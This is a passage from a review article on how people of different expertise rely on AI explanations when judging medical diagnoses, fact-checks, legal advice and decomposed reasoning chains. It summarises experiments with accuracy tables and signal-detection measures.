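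General reasoning ability also seems to have mattered. The chance that someone was deferential fell by 4.4 percentage points for each of the three short puzzles they solved. People who solved all three were therefore about 13 points less likely to be deferential than people who solved none, which is twice the difference between students and doctors.

The figures don't show resistance to the AI's errors rising steadily with experience, although Columbia DBMI states that it "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Compared with people who had one to three years of medical experience, those with 10 to 20 years were 16.4 points less likely to be deferential. But the difference was only 4.0 points for those with 5 to 10 years and 3.1 points for those with more than 20, and neither is statistically clear.

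As in the public's version of the task, people could count as deferential without following the AI. A doctor who ignored it and got 11.5% of the pictures right would count as deferential about three quarters of the time. Students who knew less than the doctors would count as deferential more often, even if they ignored the AI just as much. The adjustment included people's own ratings of their knowledge, but not their accuracy before they saw the AI's answer.

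The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the most easily misled. Deferential lay people were right 65.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answer, compared with 72.5% for the others. Part of that gap comes from the definition, because anyone who correctly answers even one case that the AI got wrong is not counted as deferential, and people who know more are more likely to do so. The students' results still suggest that training protects people somewhat from an AI's errors, but the effect is modest and its size is uncertain.

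### Deciding before or after seeing the AI

In half of the experimental conditions, people gave a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. In the other half, they saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their own answer after the AI's had disappeared from the screen.

Deciding before seeing the AI made almost no difference to final accuracy. Lay people who decided first were 0.5 points more accurate than those who saw the AI first, and doctors who decided first were 2.0 points less accurate. Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

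Seeing the AI first may have made people more deferential. Among lay people, the share who were deferential rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Among doctors who read written reasons, it rose by 19 points, or 12 after adjustment for other differences. The adjusted increase is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval roughly −4 to 29 points), although Columbia DBMI describes the effect in doctors as noticeable. The results for lay people are not significant either, but deference rose with every display.

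Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Work on diagnostic software, described in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), supports the opposite order. Suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. The two are compatible because a doctor with no diagnosis in mind will probably adopt a suggestion more readily, which helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. The best order may therefore depend on how often the AI is right and on how much worse it is to accept a wrong diagnosis than to miss a right one.

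Zewe reports another possibility, in which the person gives a diagnosis first and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider. The AI would widen the search, and the person would already have their own view to compare with the AI's suggestions.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the longest chain of reasoning gave the best results. They recruited 101 American radiologists, who averaged nearly 14 years of medical experience, and gave each of them 20 cases from a well-known quiz in the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI scan. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis for each case, producing 2,020 assessments.

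One group worked without AI. The other three saw output from GPT-4, now an old model. One of these groups saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the third saw step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The researchers kept GPT-4's mistakes in all three types of output.

| | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
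|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first choice) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Right diagnoses followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnoses followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

In the table's ranges, one end is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and the other is for cases where it was wrong. Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically clear (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). The group that saw this reasoning also did better than the group that saw only the diagnosis, by 7.2 points, and the group that saw the list, by 9.7 points.

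Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice and correct the AI's errors. However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate, so the doctors who saw this reasoning had better advice to follow. The list put the wrong diagnosis first in three more of the 20 cases than the step-by-step reasoning did. Those three cases could account for up to 15 points, which is more than the whole 9.7-point gap. The bare diagnosis was wrong in only one more case than the step-by-step reasoning, which could explain up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gap.

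To remove this advantage, the researchers looked only at cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Accuracy was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the bare diagnosis fell to 4.4 points and was no longer significant, and the list did at least as well. But the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, and accuracy was so high that GPT-4 must have been right in nearly all of them, so this comparison doesn't test how well the radiologists dealt with its errors.

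Another analysis in the paper kept all 20 cases and adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The step-by-step group still did better than the group given only the diagnosis (p = 0.016), so the reasoning may have helped for reasons other than GPT-4's accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to have helped the radiologists reject wrong diagnoses. They followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses that came with it. With the bare diagnosis, they followed 30.6% when the brief explanation was also wrong and 25.0% when it was right. Across all cases, the published percentages imply that they followed about 92% of right diagnoses and 30% of wrong ones with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 89% and 28% with the bare diagnosis. Their ability to tell right diagnoses from wrong ones (d′) was therefore almost the same in the two groups, at about 1.9 with step-by-step reasoning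 and 1.8 with the bare diagnosis.

The ranked list of five diagnoses was the only format clearly associated with over-reliance. Radiologists who saw it followed the top diagnosis in most of the cases where it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of other possibilities. This suggests that people don't always become more critical when an AI offers alternatives. In the entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people did comparatively well when they saw arguments for and against a single answer, but a ranked list contains no arguments against its first choice.

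The radiologists didn't seem to notice these differences, since they rated the formats about equally helpful. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists would have done better to copy its answer every time.

The results differed little between general and specialised radiologists. Compared with having no AI, specialists working on cases in their own field gained 13.0 points with step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.003), 7.9 with the bare diagnosis (p = 0.06) and 3.7 with the list (p = 0.35). The 57 general radiologists were assessed on all 20 cases. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning tended to do better than those who saw the bare diagnosis, but the difference narrowly missed significance even on a one-sided test, which sets an easier standard.

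The results show no sign that nearly 200 words of reasoning hindered the specialists, as the expertise reversal effect might suggest it would. But participants could choose more than one specialty, so many may be counted in both groups, and the two groups were judged on different cases. Everyone in the trial was a trained radiologist, so it can't show whether the same reasoning would help or mislead a family doctor.

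### Doctors inside and outside their own field

An experiment with 222 participants compared how radiologists and doctors in internal or emergency medicine read chest X-rays. All of them received correct advice, sometimes with marks on the image. The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate, and with them they did about as well as the radiologists. The marks had no clear effect on the radiologists' accuracy.

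The analysis tested the two groups separately, so it doesn't show that the explanatory marks helped the less expert doctors more than the radiologists, though the results look that way. Most of the X-rays were fairly easy, which left the radiologists little room to improve. On the hardest one, the marks seemed to help them too. Because all the advice was correct, the marks could have raised accuracy just by making doctors more willing to accept it.

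Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its reasoning. They recruited 28 doctors at a Chinese hospital, seven at each of four levels: doctors who had just finished their residency, senior doctors from other fields, senior blood specialists, and consultants in blood disease. Each doctor read the admission records of five patients with rare blood diseases and diagnosed each patient first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from ChatGPT-o1, and finally after reading its analysis and step-by-step reasoning.

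At first, the two less specialised groups did worse than the two groups of blood specialists. After they saw the ten suggestions, the four groups no longer differed significantly. The specialists did not improve significantly, but they had started with high scores. Reading the reasoning added no significant gain for any group. The suggestions had provided most of the benefit, perhaps because a doctor who has forgotten about a rare disease may recognise it when they see its name.

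The doctors always saw the reasoning last, though, after using the list of suggestions to revise their diagnosis. By then, they may have had little left to learn from the reasoning. A fairer test would have given some doctors the reasoning and the suggestions together. With only seven doctors at each level, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit.

When the right disease was not among the ten suggestions, doctors' answers usually stayed the same or got worse, and the reasoning didn't change that. Yu and colleagues call such lists "biased" and conclude that they can mislead doctors. Their analysis doesn't establish this, because it grouped unchanged answers with worse ones. If the AI never mentions the disease, a doctor who doesn't know it can't improve, even by rejecting every suggestion. The estimates are also extremely imprecise. The odds ratio for failing to improve after seeing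 the reasoning was 54, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to nearly 7,000.

The doctors gave lower ratings to output that had left out the right disease, but they did so after the researchers had revealed the true diagnosis. The ratings therefore don't show whether anyone was suspicious beforehand.

Specialists can benefit from AI explanations in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compared the accuracy of 76 dermatologists when they saw only an AI's predictions and when they also saw its explanations. Their average accuracy, with melanomas and harmless moles weighted equally, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations (p = 0.013). Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

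An earlier paper, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, describes AI explanations that closely matched dermatologists' own. These explanations increased the dermatologists' trust in the AI and their confidence in their diagnoses. Xu and colleagues cite the paper as finding no significant effect on accuracy. Explanations can therefore make even specialists more confident without making them noticeably better at diagnosis.

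### Why the results differ

Written reasons helped primary care doctors least, step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most, and further reasoning did not help specialists in blood disease. These results seem to conflict partly because a doctor may not be an expert at the task being tested. Primary care doctors who name the right skin disease 11.5% of the time are much closer to novices at that task than dermatologists are, so we can learn little from their results about how experts respond to explanations.

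How hard the cases are for a group also matters. The radiologists who looked at mostly easy chest X-rays and the consultants in blood disease had little to gain from any help. The radiologists in the trial by Spitzer and colleagues did gain, on cases chosen to be challenging.

The studies generated their explanations in different ways. In the dermatology study, GPT-4V had to justify whatever diagnosis it was given, so it could produce reasons for a wrong diagnosis as easily as for a right one. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 reasoned its way to its own diagnosis, which made the diagnosis correct more often. Some of the apparent benefit of reading the reasoning therefore comes from the AI's improved accuracy.

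None of these experiments provides good evidence that people at any level of training reject more of an AI's wrong diagnoses when they see its reasoning than when they see only its answer. The lay people followed more wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and the radiologists followed about as many with step-by-step reasoning as without it. The primary care doctors' accuracy doesn't show how many wrong diagnoses they followed, and the chest X-ray experiment included no wrong AI diagnoses.

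Where explanations raised accuracy, the gain seems to have come mostly from people accepting more of the AI's correct diagnoses. This helps when the AI is usually right, as it was in all of these experiments. Medical training matters more when the AI is wrong, because specialists are more likely than people with less training to know the right diagnosis.

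## Fact-checking and legal questions

Someone checking a factual claim can often find a page that settles it, whereas a doctor looking at a rash usually can't look up the right diagnosis. An AI can therefore help a fact-checker by giving a verdict with reasons, or by finding the relevant pages and letting the reader decide. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well an AI's justifications help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that better scores required external information suited to the domain.

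ChatGPT was asked to argue that a true claim was false. The claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT wrote that people had proposed future missions, so more than one spacecraft must have visited, and that Neptune's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader can reject both arguments without knowing any astronomy. But if ChatGPT had invented a second spacecraft, a reader who didn't already know that only one had visited would have needed another source to detect the error.

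### Reading an explanation or reading the source

The Neptune example comes from *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to check. One group saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, its arguments for and against the claim, or both the paragraphs and the explanation. ChatGPT, then running the now very old GPT-3.5, had the same ten paragraphs and judged 78% of the claims correctly.

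The table shows people's accuracy separately for cases where the AI's verdict was right and cases where it was wrong. We calculate d′ and c from these accuracies, counting people as accepting the AI's verdict if they reached the same one, even if they never saw it.

| | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
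| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Overall, people were 74% accurate when they read ChatGPT's explanation, 73% when they read the source paragraphs, and 59% when they saw only the claim. They needed about 1 minute per claim with the explanation and 2.5 minutes with the paragraphs. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Si and colleagues conclude that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the sources.

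The difference in d′ between paragraphs and explanations is well within the range of chance for groups of 16 people. The groups clearly differed in how far they leaned towards ChatGPT's verdict, and the effect of that on accuracy depends on how often the verdict is wrong. If people kept the same habits, explanations would produce higher accuracy than paragraphs whenever ChatGPT was right on more than about 70% of claims. The experiment can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the verdict, because no group saw the verdict alone.

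People who correctly rejected an explanation had most often noticed that it contradicted itself (40.7% of cases). For instance, ChatGPT said it was false that the judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then said he died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. People who also had the paragraphs mostly relied on those (63.5%). People who rejected a correct explanation had usually trusted their own knowledge or guessed. One accepted a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because of something they thought they remembered from a tour.

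Reading arguments for and against a claim helped little when the arguments disagreed about a fact. For example, ChatGPT argued both sides of the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. It repeated that he was third when arguing for the claim, and wrote that he was fifth when arguing against it. A reader couldn't tell from the two texts which was right, but could quickly find out from a list of managers ranked by wins.

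### Nine ways to help people check a sentence

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Participants judged whether single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini were accurate, and all of them could search the web themselves. The researchers recruited them from Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for fact-checking skill.

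A separate fact-checking AI produced several layers of help, which the researchers could show or hide. For a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, the layers would look like this:

- *Search results*: the AI's queries and the pages they found.
- *Evidence*: quotations from those pages, for example that adults need 40 mg of vitamin C a day.
- *Reasoning*: an argument that 100 g of strawberries contains 58.8 mg, so they are a good source.
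- *Judgment*: "Accurate".
- *Confidence*: 95%.

In this illustrative sample from the paper, another quotation gives the vitamin C content of fresh strawberries as 5 to 50 mg per 100 g. The reasoning omits the conflict, so only someone who reads the quotations will notice it.

The fact-checking AI was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual raters working without it were right about 75.1%. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident. It was right about only 60.5% of these, which left room for people to improve on it. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged sentences with either no help or one of nine displays. The table shows three of these groups. The 45% in the table is calculated from that group's other figures because the paper shows it only in a chart.

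| | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | −0.14 |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | −0.23 |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgment | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 0.95 | −0.60 |

Only the display of search results with evidence clearly raised overall accuracy. It improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and judgment made people much more willing to agree with the AI, as in the experiment by Si and colleagues.

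The AI's judgment seems to have been an important part of the problem. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its judgment and confidence but no reasoning also did clearly worse than people without help. Showing the judgment alone, or showing evidence and reasoning without the judgment, had smaller effects in the same direction that could be due to chance. Search results without selected quotations made no detectable difference, and neither did a debate in which people saw two full outputs arguing for opposite judgments. The debate had twice as much text as the next longest display, so many people may have ignored it.

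Evidence alone did better partly because the AI was so often wrong about these sentences. If people reacted the same way to a better AI, the full display would lead to higher accuracy than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time, close to the 70% from the earlier experiment. Jain and colleagues found that some other displays worked better than evidence on sentences where the AI was more confident, but on those sentences the AI alone was more accurate than people with any display.

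Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their judgments right, but those who saw the AI's reasoning and judgment still did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong.

Practice changed the results. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy across all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, evidence no longer detectably helped, and the full display with confidence now lowered overall accuracy. This looks like the expertise reversal effect, but it may only mean that the raters now had more right answers to lose by following an AI that was often wrong.

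Jain and colleagues also combined people and AI by accepting the AI's judgment when it was confident and using a majority vote of raters when it wasn't. This method was right for 89.3% of all sentences with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw evidence, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. The researchers acknowledge that the raters who saw evidence may have had more practice, so the evidence may not explain all of the two-point difference between the groups.

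### Crowdworkers and journalists

Neither of these experiments included experts. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) compared 406 crowdworkers with 27 journalists. Everyone rated eight news items before and after seeing the ratings of a simulated AI, which was wrong about two of the items. Some people saw only the rating, some also saw highlighted passages and a readability score, and some saw a written explanation.

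With the AI's help, crowdworkers improved from 73% to 82% and journalists from 88% to 89%. The journalists already got about seven of the eight items right on average, so they could improve by only about one item. Schmitt and colleagues report that written explanations brought crowdworkers close to the journalists' level. The remaining gap was not statistically significant, but only ten journalists saw those explanations, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

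The explanations may also have been better than an AI's would be, because people wrote them using fact-checking websites. They could include facts from outside the news item, so readers received some evidence along with the argument.

Journalists agreed with the AI much less often than crowdworkers did on the two items it got wrong. The researchers had chosen one clearly true item and one clearly false one to make these mistakes easier to spot. As in the medical studies, people who knew more would have agreed less with a wrong rating even if they had ignored the AI's rating.

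*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) seems to be a second analysis of this experiment, not a replication, because its participant numbers and test statistics match. It adds that people's accuracy varied more with written explanations. When the researchers asked how people judge an article's reliability, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation or credibility.

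Because journalists sometimes disagree with each other, *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (2021) scored panels of crowdworkers and panels of journalists by how well each predicted another journalist's rating. Crowdworkers' judgments improved when they searched for evidence or read it, without an AI arguing for a verdict.

### When readers can check the explanation

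Two experiments from 2026 had conflicting results on whether explanations are still harmful when readers can compare them with the source. *Show me the evidence* (2026) studied how 208 crowdworkers used an AI's explanations and the evidence behind its verdicts. According to the summary in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who saw explanations over-relied on the AI no more than people who saw none. Many used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. Those who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more, although this doesn't show which came first.

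In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers against a PDF document. Some also had passages selected by a search tool, and others had an AI's explanation. Both saved time, but the explanations made people rely on the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. An accurate passage can still leave out an exception that appears later in the document. The paper recommends passages for simple checks and suggests that reading the whole document may be more accurate for complex ones.

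The type of task may explain some of the difference. In the PDF experiment, an explanation could save people the work of finding the right page, so those who trusted it had less reason to search the document.

### Explanations on a law school admission test

Some questions contain all the information needed to check an answer. The law school admission test used by Bansal and colleagues, for example, measures reasoning and requires no knowledge of law. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people questions from this test with either an AI's answer alone or the answer plus one of several additions.

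| | Agreed with right AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both to accept right answers and to correct wrong ones, while the explanations in the fact-checking experiments did not do both. These percentages imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people who read its explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers, possibly because they could check each step against the question. Readers can seldom do this with legal advice, because its correctness depends on statutes and cases they may never have seen.

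### Lay people reading legal advice

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues (2024) asked lay people in the UK how confident they would feel acting on advice about traffic, planning and property law. Lawyers had written half of the advice each person saw, and ChatGPT had written the other half. When people didn't know who had written it, they rated ChatGPT's advice at 7.23 out of 9 and the lawyers' at 6.74. In a second experiment, the difference was smaller but in the same direction (7.08 and 6.82). When people knew the source, the ratings hardly differed.

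The lawyers' advice averaged 170 words and ChatGPT's 124, so length doesn't explain the preference for ChatGPT's advice. ChatGPT's wording was harder to read, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also note that lawyers tend to hedge.

Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the results don't show that people preferred worse advice. But one case shows what a lay reader could miss. A man had received a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and stated that the section prohibits unnecessary obstruction of the road. The lawyer presumed the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which prohibits breaking an order in force for a particular road. Both answers cite a law, apply it to the facts and recommend seeing a solicitor. A reader who looked up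 the law by name might have become suspicious, but working out which law the ticket referred to takes legal knowledge.

In a third experiment, people could tell the two kinds of advice apart only slightly better than chance. They would have picked out the lawyer's text about 59% of the time if given one of each kind. The three experiments had 288 participants in total.

### Legal workers reading contracts

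In the study by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, people with degrees in administration and law who worked in legal jobs decided whether a confidentiality agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. An AI gave its answer and confidence. Some participants also saw highlights on the words that had influenced the AI, or similar examples from its training data, but nobody saw written reasoning.

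The researchers gave people seven minutes per statement. In a small trial without AI, all five participants had judged a short contract correctly, and four of the five had judged a long one correctly. The researchers argue that if experts can get the answer by reading carefully, advice can't make them more accurate and is useful only if it helps them work faster. An experiment without a time limit would therefore test experts who don't need the AI. But a result obtained under a time limit may not apply to a lawyer with more time.

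Even under time pressure, the AI's help was of little use. Whatever they were shown, people scored at least 9.6 points below the AI alone on a combined measure of accuracy. When the AI was wrong, they were right 26.9% of the time without highlights and 14.8% with them. Those percentages are consistent with counts as small as 7 out of 26 and 4 out of 27, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

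Some of the answers counted as AI mistakes may have been correct. In a follow-up that used only contracts the AI had supposedly misread, one of the researchers reviewed 29 judgments and decided that the official answer was wrong in 11 of them. Rescoring the 29 judgments with the corrected answers raised people's score from 34.9% to 79.4%. Participants in the follow-up also reported that the highlights often led them to the right clause even though the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This fits the DeepMind results, in which people gained more from what the AI had found than from its conclusions.

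### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite court cases that don't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an American lawyer relied on such cases in a claim against an airline, and the court rebuked him. Schneiders and colleagues describe another filing, prepared with Google's Bard. The court searched for the cases it cited, but nobody could find them.

These lawyers had the training to judge a legal argument, but legal training isn't enough to tell whether a case is real, because an invented case can also have a plausible name, court and year. Someone has to search for the case, which a lay person with access to a good legal database can do as well as a judge. Having that access and using it every time matter most. But most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked on any of the links they were shown. Software can do some of the checking. At DeepMind, a program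 confirmed that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results.

Finding the case shows only that it exists. The reader still needs legal skill to decide whether the judgment supports the point, whether a later court has overruled it and whether the facts are similar enough. A lay reader who finds that every citation is real may trust the advice too much.

### How to compare lawyers with lay people

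No published experiment seems to compare how well lawyers and lay people judge AI legal answers with and without the reasoning. Legal experts have mostly acted as graders. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), seven Korean lawyers checked whether AI reasoning covered each issue in a case and reached the right conclusion on it. In *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), 50 law students rated legal texts and guessed whether a person or an AI had written them. For *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), legal experts assessed the passages that software picked out to explain its predictions of human rights rulings.

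A polished argument can hide legal errors. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), an AI grader gave AI-written answers to a Polish legal exam very high marks for their use of legal provisions and flow of logic, but the human examiners found many legal and logical weaknesses that it had largely overlooked. Lay readers might make the same mistake, but the study did not test them.

To compare the two groups directly, researchers would give both the same AI answers to short problems in one area of law, half of them wrong. They would randomly assign people to see the answer alone, the answer with reasoning, the answer with the relevant statutes and cases, or the answer with both. Half of the participants would work under a time limit. Several specialists would need to agree on the correct answers beforehand, because even experts differ. When three legal experts scored the same 50 answers for *LEXam*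 (2025), their scores had an average correlation of 0.70.

The wrong answers should contain different kinds of error, since legal training probably matters more for some than for others:

| Error in the AI's answer | What a reader needs to catch it | Likely advantage for lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | A database and the habit of using it | Small |
| Real case that doesn't support the point | The judgment and the skill to read it | Large |
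| Right rule, wrongly applied | An understanding of the rule | Moderate, if the text of the rule is shown |
| Missing issue | Knowledge of what the answer should cover | Largest for specialists in that area |

Suppose 50 lawyers and 50 lay people see only the answers, another 50 of each also see the reasoning, and each person judges ten wrong answers. The study could then estimate the difference between the two groups in how much the reasoning changes their acceptance of wrong answers, with a standard error of up to about 4.5 percentage points, or somewhat more because judgments by the same person tend to be alike. That is precise enough to detect a large difference, but comparing the four kinds of error separately would take several times as many participants.

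## Whether smaller reasoning steps are easier for non-experts to check

The hope behind decomposed reasoning is that non-experts can judge parts of an argument they can't judge as a whole. For example, a lay reader who can't evaluate a legal argument may still be able to check whether a statute contains the words the AI quotes.

### When checking costs less than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves people's decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI states only that a route exists, a person has to solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the AI also draws the route, they can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. Explanations like this help because checking them takes much less work than solving the problem.

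The reader still needs to know what counts as a valid way to reach the answer, but breaking a question into smaller steps can reduce how much they need to know. For example, someone who has heard of neither band can answer "Was the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore?" by looking up when each one formed (1996 and 2004) and comparing the dates. Each step takes little effort and no expertise.

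Fok and Weld sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed verification. In all five cases where they did, people with the AI's help outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing people the AI's advice and confidence was enough without an explanation. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld sorted the results after they were published. Some of their choices are also debatable, such as classifying explanations of law school test questions as not allowing verification, although a reader can check them against the question.

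Small changes to a task can make the same explanation much less useful. Suppose the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest. A route to that exit doesn't help much, because the reader also needs to know how far away the other two are. If the AI draws a route that crosses a wall, the reader learns that this route fails, but not whether another one exists.

### What decomposition changes in the model

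Researchers have also used decomposition to make displayed reasoning more faithful, meaning closer to how the model actually reached its answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested a method called *factored decomposition* on a model that is now very old. It works like this:

1. The model writes a list of subquestions.
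2. It answers each one in a separate session, where it cannot see the original question.
3. It puts those answers into the remaining subquestions, revises the list and repeats the process until it has enough information.
4. It reads all the subquestions and answers, then answers the original question.

The separate sessions keep out misleading hints. If a user writes "I think the correct answer is B", that remark isn't in the model's context while it works out when Paramore formed.

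The researchers used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to compare this method with ordinary chain of thought and with subquestions that the model wrote and answered in one continuous text. To test whether the final answer depended on the reasoning, they put a mistake into one step, had the model continue from there and checked whether the answer changed. They also measured how much accuracy fell when the user suggested a wrong answer.

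| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one text | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Factored decomposition was the most faithful method on both tests, but the methods differed little on a third test, in which the answer to every sample question was "A".

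No person judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that more faithful reasoning leads to better human judgment. It could help readers who find a mistake, because a mistake in factored reasoning is a better sign that the answer is wrong. With a chain of thought, the model mostly gave the same answer with or without the mistake, so the answer may well be right anyway. Readers still have to find the mistake, though, and faithfulness doesn't make that easier. Factored decomposition was also about 4 points less accurate than the chain of thought, which leaves people with more wrong answers to catch.

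A reader also cannot see how faithful the reasoning is. Both decomposition methods produced the same two subquestions and answers for the question about the two bands. Yet one method lost three times as much accuracy as the other when a user suggested a wrong answer.

### Ten steps and one flaw

Even if every step is easier than the whole problem, a reader has to judge many steps, and their mistakes add up. A simple model illustrates this. Suppose a chain of reasoning has ten steps, and a flawed chain has exactly one flawed step. The reader judges each step independently and rejects the chain if any step looks wrong. If they spot a flawed step with probability *s* and wrongly doubt a sound one with probability *f*, then:

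chance of rejecting a flawed chain = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)⁹

chance of rejecting a sound chain = 1 − (1 − *f*)¹⁰

The table applies these formulas to an invented expert and three invented novices.

| | Flaws spotted (*s*) | Sound steps doubted (*f*) | Flawed chains rejected | Sound chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 80% | 1% | 82% | 10% |
| Novice | 40% | 10% | 77% | 65% |
| Novice who spots more flaws | 80% | 10% | 92% | 65% |
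| Novice with fewer false doubts | 40% | 2% | 50% | 18% |

The ordinary novice rejects nearly as many flawed chains as the expert does, but also rejects most of the sound ones, and so barely distinguishes flawed chains from sound ones. The novice's discrimination (d′) is about 1.0 for a single step but only 0.34 for the whole chain. When the novice doubts a step in a flawed chain, that step is the flawed one less than a third of the time.

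The novice could instead reject a chain only if at least two steps look wrong. They would then reject 38% of flawed chains and 26% of sound ones, which leaves d′ almost unchanged at 0.33. Spotting more flaws or doubting fewer sound steps would help. If the AI is usually right, doubting fewer sound steps matters more, because most chains people read will be sound.

Splitting ten steps into twenty doubles the chances to doubt something true, so smaller steps help only if they make each judgment much more reliable. Doubts are unlikely to be independent, because a reader who doesn't understand the notation may doubt every step that uses it. That would make false alarms less common than the model predicts, but it wouldn't help the reader find the flaw.

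### Where decomposition fails

Splitting a problem into smaller steps sometimes leaves all the difficulty in one step. If an AI split the diagnosis of a mole into "Are the two halves uneven?" and "Does this unevenness suggest cancer?", a novice could answer only the first question, so almost all of the reasoning would go unchecked.

The error can also be in how the AI split the question. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a claim that Cristiano Ronaldo and his team lost all their international matches. GPT-4o split it into "Cristiano Ronaldo has a team" and a second part that repeated the claim. This split is clumsy but harmless, because the second part still decides the verdict. A worse split would divide "Ann and Bob together own most of the company" into "Ann owns most of the company" and "Bob owns most of the company". If they own 30% each, the original claim is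 true but both parts are false, so a reader who judged both parts correctly would wrongly reject the claim.

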